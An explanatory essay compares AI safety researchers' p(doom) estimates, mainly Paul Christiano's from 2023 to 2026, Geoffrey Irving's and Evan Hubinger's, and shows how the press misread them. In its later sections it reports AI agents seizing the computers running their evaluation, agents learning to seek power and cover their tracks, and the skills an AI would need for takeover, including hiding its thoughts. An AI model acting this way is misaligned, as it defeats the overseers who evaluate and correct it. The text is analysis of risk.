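# How far apart the p(doom) estimates of AI oversight optimists and pessimists are

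## What p(doom) means and who counts as an optimist

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. For years it was slang within that community. It spread to newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI.

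People who work on AI safety disagree widely about p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Other researchers think there is a decent chance that AI systems can help people supervise more capable ones. Colleagues call these researchers optimists, which in this debate only means that they are more hopeful than Yudkowsky, not that they expect AI to be safe. Many of them put the chance of AI takeover, extinction or a ruined future somewhere between about 10% and 50%, while Yudkowsky and Soares put it above 90%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers in general gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years, so a safety "optimist" is often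 more worried than the typical AI researcher.

### The terms

"Doom" can refer to several different events. Extinction means that every human dies, so a plague that spared ten thousand people on remote islands would not count. Some estimates are instead for "most humans die". AI takeover means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them, whether or not humans survive. Automated companies and armies might ignore every government while people go on living comfortably. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and would include a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, even if everyone survived and humans still gave the orders.

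The boundary of that last category is unclear. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host Daniel Filan gave a common definition of existential risk as something that limits humanity's possibilities about as drastically as extinction would. His guest Paul Christiano, the researcher most often named as the leading optimist, broadly accepted it but said he had no clear line between drastic and moderate losses, and that he often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. That fraction is different from a probability of doom, since a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both give an expected loss of 10%.

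Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost everything. Many people give their p(doom) as a conditional probability, which assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds it, and a 40% chance that it causes extinction if they do. That person could correctly give their p(doom) as 40% with that assumption, or as 20%, the product of the two, without it.

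AI-assisted oversight, also called scalable oversight, means supervising capable AI systems with the help of other AI systems. For example, no programmer can read a million lines of code that an AI wrote overnight, but a second AI can look for flaws and point the programmer to them. In some proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. An oversight optimist thinks that some method of this sort has a substantial chance of working, but someone who puts that chance at 60% may still expect disaster in much of the other 40%.

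### How the label arose

The label grew out of a disagreement about method. In 2016 many people at MIRI thought nobody could align an advanced AI system (get it to try to do what people want) without first understanding intelligence far more deeply than anyone then did. Christiano, who was at UC Berkeley, thought ordinary machine learning was a reasonable place to start. That June he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. One was how to supervise a system when it is impractical for people to check everything it does.

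In November 2016 Christiano made the case more generally, considering the possibility that people would build human-level AI from known techniques, without new insight into how intelligence works. He argued that showing such a system to be impossible to align would require ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came close. He also thought waiting would not help much, because researchers were mostly not held back by a lack of the details they would learn later. If the problem was impossible, it would be vital to find out early, because the only remaining defence would be an agreement not to build such AI. This position is more hopeful than MIRI's, but Christiano also wrote that no method was ready to use. He thought that if such AI arrived the next day, things would probably be all right, but the chance of very bad outcomes would be unreasonably high.

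The word "optimism" came into regular use with a set of interviews in 2019. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was looking for arguments that advanced AI would be safe by default. It interviewed Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis, and *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* lists the conversations. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, described the interviewees as only "relatively optimistic".

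In August 2019 Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) made no additional effort to prevent it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports this figure, which he had not yet adjusted for what other researchers believed. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones. Developers would then fix the underlying problem, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else. He pointed to research on fairness, which boomed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He also expected systems up to perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans to think largely in concepts that humans share. People could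 therefore understand those systems and ask them for help with the stronger ones that came next, which is close to AI-assisted oversight.

Shah himself said that much of this depends on gradual progress. In his 2020 newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, which summarised four of the interviews, he recalled giving a 70% chance of doom if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though he was far less confident in this figure than in his others. If "doom" means the same thing in both estimates, an overall risk of 10% and a 70% risk given a jump imply that he put the probability of such a jump at one in seven at most.

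Reports of the 90% figure also gave it different meanings. The interviewer had asked how likely it was that things would go well by default. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the forum post that announced the interview, reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe", while AI Impacts' summary limited the figure to extinction by AI working against humans. Shah said the narrow version was the best one, and that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. The post had also called his figure unusually large, and a reader asked for evidence, pointing out that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty of reason to enter the field. The reply was that this was a personal impression, mostly from conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shah therefore counted as an optimist, at least in that post, by comparison with a fairly small group of people.

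In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, held a week after Shah's interview, Christiano said AI safety was worth working on because AI "poses a large risk". He estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort might halve this. He argued partly from base rates that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, because a hundred of them would leave less than 0.003% of it (0.9 to the power of 100). He also saw several "saving throws", any one of which would be enough: there may be no real problem, moderate effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems.

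Readers reasonably found the base-rate argument odd. It shows that a randomly chosen hazard is unlikely to be so destructive, but AI was not chosen at random, and a world can contain several lethal hazards at once. The saving throws are the stronger part of the case, but they may not be independent, since people who underestimate the problem are also less likely to coordinate.

Bergal (2019) listed further points on which Christiano differed from MIRI. One concerned the argument that evolution shows training cannot control what a mind ends up wanting. Christiano replied that people could probably breed animals that were slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile, if they tried. He also set a lower bar for success, which was to leave the first generation of smarter AI systems in as good a position as humans had been in when they built them, without requiring a guarantee about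 every later generation.

Gleave and Hanson show how loosely the label "optimist" fitted. Gleave gave about a 10% chance that the alignment problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests. Hanson, an economist, expected human-level AI to take centuries and thought about a hundred people were enough to monitor the problem for now. His optimism came from doubting the standard story of AI risk and had little to do with AI-assisted oversight.

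The interviewees did share an expectation of gradual progress, as Bergal noticed, and several expected people to fix problems as they appeared. Her impression was that MIRI's researchers expected fast and possibly discontinuous progress, and thought developers would have an incentive to patch the symptoms of a problem and redeploy. She also said that many of the optimists' reasons were not very technical and that economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge them. That seems right, and it means the optimists of 2019 were partly forecasting how companies and researchers would behave under pressure.

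### How outsiders heard it

Some people close to MIRI thought the field itself had encouraged the misreading. In April 2021, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI that seeks power. Carlsmith later raised this figure to above 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, replied in the comments that the 5% estimate amounted to 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen. He worried more broadly that people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, habitually understated their numbers in public.

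Bensinger gave three examples. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but gave no upper bound. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within 100 years between 1% and 10%, though Bensinger believed that most safety researchers at the leading groups would have said more than 10% at the time. Christiano's original draft of a 2019 essay led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely. Bensinger argued that uncertainty isn't a reason for optimism. He suspected that some people began with a private figure of 25% or 70%, worried about looking like crackpots, and lowered it, though he said he did not know whether this applied to Carlsmith.

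The essay was Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which is easy to misread. Christiano opens by saying that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. But he then describes two kinds of catastrophe, one of which ends in sudden breakdown after AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake. Someone who read only the opening could think he was arguing that the danger was smaller, when he was describing a different way it could arise. His later remarks invited a similar mistake. In one exchange with readers, he said that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, which implies only that he put the probability of catastrophe below one half.

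Bensinger's evidence is mixed. Shah doubted his claim about what most safety researchers believed and offered to bet against it, and Carlsmith replied that inflating a number out of caution is a mistake too. But the charge about *What failure looks like* requires only that readers mistook a claim about the form of a disaster for a claim about its likelihood, regardless of who was right about the risk.

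In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that Christiano, who had led alignment research at the company until 2021, was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety and security committee. In his own announcement, Christiano warned of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His all-things-considered estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

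On LessWrong, one commenter said Christiano had built his career partly on respectable, never alarming prose, which let him serve as an "optimistic counterweight" to the people sounding the alarm. Another disagreed, at least about his role in the public debate. The first replied that the field had two main thinkers for much of the previous decade, Yudkowsky, who considered alignment extremely hard, and Christiano, who considered it relatively easy. But commenters also brought up the 2016 essay, whose author was plainly unhappy with the situation. They came close to agreeing that Christiano had been a counterweight to Yudkowsky within the AI safety community, though the objection that he had not been one in the wider public debate remained. The 2019 interview fits this reading well, since Christiano was more hopeful than MIRI in it but still called the risk large.

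### People who think the risk negligible

Oversight optimists are a different group from people who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability of doom from AI below 0.01% in remarks reported in April 2024, and called it less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. The investor Marc Andreessen's estimate, as of June 2024, was zero. Neither man's confidence depends on AI-assisted oversight working, while the oversight optimists' confidence depends heavily on it.

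In percentage points, a researcher at 10% is much closer to LeCun, at 0.01%, than to Yudkowsky. In odds, even an optimist at the low end of the range is closer to 90% than to LeCun. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. Odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's view, because evidence multiplies odds. Going from 0.01% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 1,100, while going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81.

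Comparisons of p(doom) estimates depend on which outcome each person means, over what time horizon, and under what policies. One person might estimate the chance of extinction within three years, and another the chance of AI takeover at any time if no government intervenes. Their numbers could be very different even if they agreed on how likely each outcome is.

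## Paul Christiano's estimates, 2023 to 2026

Christiano's p(doom) estimates look less consistent than they are because people quote them without saying which of several versions of the question he was answering. In April 2023 he published a list of estimates and gave rougher ones on the podcast *Bankless*. In autumn 2026 he gave new ones in a statement about joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, in the Hinton Lectures (an annual series on AI safety) and on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. In the table, "expected" means the figure allows for the precautions he thought people would take.

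| Date and place | Outcome | Period | Precautions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, list | AI takeover | No limit, but nearly all within ten years of powerful AI | Expected | 22% |
| April 2023, list | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | Expected | 20% |
| April 2023, list | Irreversibly ruined future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Expected | 46% |
| April 2023, *Bankless* | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | Not stated | Not stated | 10–20% |
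| April 2023, *Bankless* | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Not stated | About 50% |
| 9 September 2026, board statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | Expected | 4% |
| 9 September 2026, board statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | Expected | 15% |
| 9 November 2026, Hinton Lectures | AI takeover | Not stated | Fastest, easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" |
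| 16 November 2026, *Dwarkesh Podcast* | AI takeover | One year | Apparently expected | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November 2026, *Dwarkesh Podcast* | AI takeover | One year | None that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November 2026, *Dwarkesh Podcast* | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowing | About one in three |

### The April 2023 list

People often asked Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. He thought they tended to confuse dying with having a bad future, so he gave separate estimates for the two.

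Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, the sum of two cases. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, including anything that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. He gave the other 7% to a case where those systems do not take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. For example, a company might train an AI that does as its developers ask, and a few years later that AI might design a successor that nobody understands or can stop.

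Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans, by which he meant more than half, die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that can make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that they die because of an AI takeover at 11%. The remaining 9 percentage points were for other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change soon afterwards.

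Christiano's largest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity "has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI. He added the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and another 15% for other ways of ruining the future during a period of fast technological change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. This 15% is separate from the 15% in the takeover estimate. The sum leaves out the 11% for deaths from takeover because the 22% already includes them, so adding the full 20% for mass death to the 22% would count those deaths twice.

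Takeover therefore makes up less than half of the 46%. This matters for the debate about AI-assisted oversight, which is mainly meant to stop AI systems from escaping human control. If Christiano had been certain in 2023 that oversight would prevent any AI takeover, and nothing else had changed, his numbers would still imply about a 31% chance of a ruined future (24 points out of the remaining 78). That is well above the p(doom) of most AI researchers.

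In the last sum, Christiano called the 9% an extinction probability, though he had first defined it as most humans dying. He later said that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two were very similar in that case. A reader pointed out that the remaining 54% includes futures that are not good. For example, a dictator might rule for a thousand years before things improved, which would be neither good nor irreversible.

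All of these figures are all-things-considered probabilities. Christiano confirmed to a reader that they account for people doing their best to prevent AI risk. He would have put the probability of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it.

He also warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He called them best guesses and joked that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, which is even less precise than rounding 46% to 50%. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. The odds at 66% are about four times the odds at 33%. If he had said 60% a month later, readers could not have told whether he had changed his mind. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

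How Christiano's estimates add up is more useful than the individual numbers, because the sums show which outcomes he was counting and which of them overlap. The estimates are too imprecise for the difference between 20% and 22% to matter.

One reader, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, was surprised by Christiano's 46%, having thought his figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. Even people who followed his work could assume that his estimate for takeover, or for death, covered everything that might go wrong.

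### How one interview became both "20%" and "50%"

The press made the same mistake within days. In his *Bankless* interview, Christiano said there was maybe a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said that "overall" the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI was more like 50-50. Bove (2023) quoted both remarks in *Fortune* but used only the smaller estimate in the headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*.

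Both remarks are close to figures in the list he published at about the same time. The 10–20% is near his 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover, though it covers a broader outcome, since "many" humans can be fewer than half. The 50-50 is near his 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. Christiano was answering two different questions, but headlines used only one of his answers.

Al-Sibai's *Futurism* article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the smaller range and dropped the bottom. *The Independent* instead ran a headline on 3 May 2023 about a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". The two figures differ by a factor of two and a half, although both came from the same conversation.

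Al-Sibai quoted the 50-50 remark further down, but introduced it by saying that all bets are off once AI passes the "human sentience threshold". Christiano doesn't mention sentience in the quotation. The introduction also makes it sound as if the danger rises from 20% to 50% when AI reaches some level of ability. In Christiano's list, the 20% for mass death and the 46% for a ruined future cover the same ten years, and the 46% is higher because it includes more kinds of disaster.

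Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates has one row per person, so its editors also had to choose one estimate for Christiano. They chose 50% and dated it 3 May 2023, the day of the *Independent* article. In a footnote, they explain that the 50% is for an irreversibly ruined future and give about 20% each for takeover and extinction. The choice is reasonable, because a ruined future is the closest of his outcomes to an existential catastrophe. But the footnote uses "human extinction" where Christiano wrote that most humans die, and readers who look only at the percentages will miss the footnote. The row still had the 2023 figure in autumn 2026.

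### What he said in 2026

Christiano was head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute from 2024 to 2026. He then returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded in 2021, shortly before he joined OpenAI's board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the 4% and 15% in a footnote to his warning about loss of control.

There he repeated his 2023 warning that such numbers express subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable answers. The estimate is for loss of control, which is close to what he elsewhere calls AI takeover, so the nearest figure in the 2023 list is the 22%. The 46% covers a much broader range of outcomes.

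In the same statement, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This conditional claim is compatible with his 4% estimate for the coming year, which also accounts for the good chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that year and the chance that alignment improves or developers slow down.

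In October, ahead of the lectures, he told reporters there was a "real chance", over roughly six to 18 months, of AI systems that humanity would find very hard to beat if they tried to escape human control or fight people openly, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. This is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and doesn't yet cover how likely they are to try.

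Christiano began the first Hinton Lecture, on 9 November, by saying there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He said that after such a takeover, a person who wanted to stop the AI systems would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He didn't put a number on "high". He said that nobody has a good model or a set of similar past events to work from, and that someone might reasonably say 10%, 50% or 90%.

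He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect people to develop AI that quickly, but he still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses.

He also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an AI accident. Taken literally, this means AI is more likely to kill them than cancer, which causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, where he was speaking. That requires a lifetime chance of dying in an AI accident of at least about 20%, rather than 25%, because people who die that way can't also die of cancer. This is a rough inference from one sentence in a lecture, but it is close to his 2023 estimate of the probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful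 AI.

Some reporters again changed what Christiano's estimate referred to. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", but Christiano gave no such period. A one-year reading also fits badly with his statement a week later that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Both estimates could hold for the same year only if AI took over in many cases without being superintelligent, or if the fastest path were much faster than the current one.

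That one-in-three estimate is from the transcript in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked Christiano how likely AI systems were to take over or disempower humanity in the next six to 12 months. Christiano said the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that would slow them much.

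Constantin (2026) quoted Christiano's remark accurately, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than the remark. Christiano's September estimate was 4%, which is already nearer to 10% than to 1% by ratio (a factor of 2.5 versus a factor of 4), so the remark doesn't by itself show that his estimate had risen. Someone who compared the numbers by subtraction would place 4% nearer to 1% and conclude from the remark that his estimate had risen to at least 5.5%.

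### What he changed his mind about

Nearly all of the variation in Christiano's estimates comes from changes in the question. His 2023 estimate of 46% covers every kind of permanent ruin within ten years of powerful AI, whenever that arrives. His September 2026 estimate of 4% covers loss of control in a single year. His November 2026 estimate of about 50% assumes that people develop AI as recklessly as possible, and it is about the same as his 2023 estimate for takeover with no effort to avoid it.

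Christiano changed his mind about timing. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By November 2026, he thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed. The two milestones may not be identical, and the second estimate is conditional, but it covers only one year, while his 2023 estimate for 2030 covered about six.

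A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the risk. In 2023, applying his 22% chance of takeover to the 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 would have given him about 3% for a takeover by then, or nearly 7% if he thought AI that arrived early was twice as dangerous. His September 2026 estimate for the next three years was 15%, so his estimate of the risk in the late 2020s seems to have risen by a factor of between two and five. This would be weak evidence on its own, because he holds his numbers loosely. But he said plainly on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that his most obvious mistake had been to expect much slower progress, and that this had already been clear a year earlier.

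It is harder to tell whether he thinks the alignment problem is more difficult than he did in 2023. He cites its "continued difficulty" as a reason for his September view, which could mean that the problem has got worse or that it hasn't got better. None of the autumn figures is for extinction or a ruined future, so they can't be used to update his 20% or his 46%.

Christiano expects faster progress mainly because AI may soon automate AI research. In September, he described a loop in which better algorithms produce more and better automated researchers, who then find better algorithms. The loop could still stall, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both limits. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the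 nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

He described a similar picture before he gave it this date. In 2023 he told *Bankless* that he imagined a transition of something like a year, in which AI went from being a pretty big deal to accelerating change and then to further acceleration.

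Two developments in the two months before the podcast shifted his view further. One was AI's success in mathematics and computer science. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued in the second Hinton Lecture that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed similarly. He admitted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said it also gets far more attention and investment.

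The comparison is a good reason to take the possibility of a sudden jump seriously, but it is a weaker basis for predicting one. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, while researchers may need weeks of expensive training runs to find out whether a new training method works.

The other development was data from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and began as a team inside ARC. Christiano said the data was consistent with AI progress roughly doubling in speed over the previous six to 12 months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. One commentator who largely agreed with him thought that anyone following the benchmarks and listening to staff at AI labs should have expected this. If so, the data confirmed a trend that Christiano had been slow to accept.

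He has also seen more evidence that AI systems might try to take control. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he had long thought an agent could learn from this to seek power and cover its tracks. By September he was saying that recent incidents showed this was more than a theoretical possibility. In the incident he discussed most in November, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano argued that this happened in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

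Those are large exceptions. An agent that seizes control of its test to get a high score might stop once it has the score, and people might notice the problem while they can still fix it. Christiano said that incidents like this had done only very small-scale harm. He worries that much more capable systems with the same habits could do irreversible harm.

Poor security also affects his estimate, because it makes slowing down harder. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a laboratory noticed danger halfway through an intelligence explosion and paused, someone could steal its model or methods and carry on. He thought that fixing security would take months, possibly six to 12, and that laboratories should stop improving their training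 algorithms until it was fixed.

Christiano still expects people to depend on AI to supervise AI, but he sounds less than confident in this approach. At the October briefing, he predicted that humans would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, which brings its own risks. Patel summarises his view as that no single current approach has a better than 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Several approaches could still have a combined chance above 50%, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. BetaKit reports that he put the chance of success for ARC's own research, meant as a backup if today's methods fail, closer to 10% than to 50%.

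## Estimates from other researchers who rely on AI-assisted oversight

Most other researchers who hope to use AI to supervise AI give figures in the same broad range as Christiano's, but one of his closest collaborators is considerably more pessimistic about extinction. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws.

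### Geoffrey Irving

Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). He left in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment. That October, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026). He thought people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome, but that period doesn't apply to the deaths themselves. Christiano's closest estimate, from 2023, was a 20% chance that more than half of humanity would die.

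Irving gave the same answer, comparing it to a coin toss, in video interviews with current and former AI lab staff by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the figure without any condition, and his essay has none either. But one public list of p(doom) estimates, citing his mid-October post on X, records the figure as assuming that someone creates superintelligence. If he thought there was an 80% chance of someone creating superintelligence, a 50% estimate conditional on that would be 40% overall, while a 50% overall estimate would be about 63% if someone creates it.

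The difference is small compared with his own uncertainty. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which draws on a story in the British *Express*, he used to say 10–90% because he didn't feel he could place the risk more exactly, and later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of that range. He expects his estimate to stay in that range until people either survive superintelligence or don't. So his 50% mostly reflects how little he thinks anyone knows, and he could have reached it without finding any particular argument for doom convincing.

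In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026, Irving said the leading companies all plan to combine training a model to have a good character, having models help supervise themselves as they get stronger, and monitoring them closely. He thought this could work, but he didn't think anyone had a strong argument that it would. He expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but said it could take 10 to 20.

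Irving mainly worries about what happens when models become better than the people supervising them. All of the evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than humans in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" once that changes. He told Reed that around 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed polite, but it wrote horrible racist poems. Irving thinks better models may generalise better, but that companies are relying on this too much. He and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already disagreeing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

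Irving argues that a serious enough alignment failure in a superintelligence might not be easy to notice and correct, unlike a chatbot's bad poem, whereas developers can always try again if an experiment produces a weak model.

Irving illustrates his hope for oversight with an analogy to Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go, and called the vote when enough of his opponents were away. A second Johnson on the other side would have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed. Irving thinks a well-designed training process could set AI systems against each other in this way and solve much of the problem.

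He is also "fairly optimistic the problem has a solution", but he explained this by saying that someone will have solved alignment in 50, 100 or a thousand years. He was speaking on The Cognitive Revolution podcast while he was at AISI, in the episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In the same episode, he said that current methods would not give "a lot of nines" of reliability (99.9% is three nines) and that they could all fail for the same reason. Superintelligence is perhaps three years away, so someone could believe that alignment is solvable and still expect roughly even odds of doom.

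The essay also explains how AI might kill everyone. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, Irving thinks it would need only four skills: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating among many agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for. This is better support for the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone than for any estimate of how likely it is to do so.

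### Evan Hubinger

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X on 9 September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

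In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. This fits his November 2025 *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of a typical human.

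Hubinger's figure sounds lower than Irving's, but it is a minimum, and it only covers outcomes in which someone builds superintelligence within ten years, it takes over, and it kills everyone before the ten years are up. Suppose he thought there was an 80% chance of superintelligence in that time, and that half of takeovers would kill everyone soon enough. A 10% chance of extinction would then require a 25% chance of takeover if someone builds superintelligence (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1), or 20% overall. His estimate of "more than 10%" would require a higher chance of takeover.

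Christiano's 2023 figures support the one-half, since they have AI takeover killing most humans about half the time. But Hubinger may assume a different fraction. If he thinks an AI that had taken over would almost always kill everyone, his takeover estimate could be barely above his extinction estimate. It could even be lower if he thinks there is a substantial chance that people will use AI to make a plague that kills everyone.

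### How the public heard Hubinger

Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Hubinger's reply made it far more explosive. Many people saw the reply as a terrible communications mistake or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's IPO. Axios also noted that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but that nobody would board a plane if Boeing's head of safety talked that way about the next generation of aircraft.

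Some of the coverage confused two different deadlines. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and set the deadline at the next football World Cup. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as extinction by 2030. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade", while the article itself uses "within the next decade". If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

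Critics also objected to the number itself. Shendruk argued that it sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise nobody has, because no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She pointed to a study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction this century at 0.38%.

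They are right that nobody can check these numbers against past cases, and a newspaper reader could easily have taken Hubinger's 10% for a measurement. But the objection applies equally to 0.38%, which Véliz thinks is probably closer to the truth, and ignorance alone isn't a reason to pick the smaller number. Geoffrey Hinton, who also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, still told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

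Politicians mostly responded to the warning rather than the arithmetic. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions about AI in the Commons and that the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Irving thought this was too little, since a company can also stop on its own.

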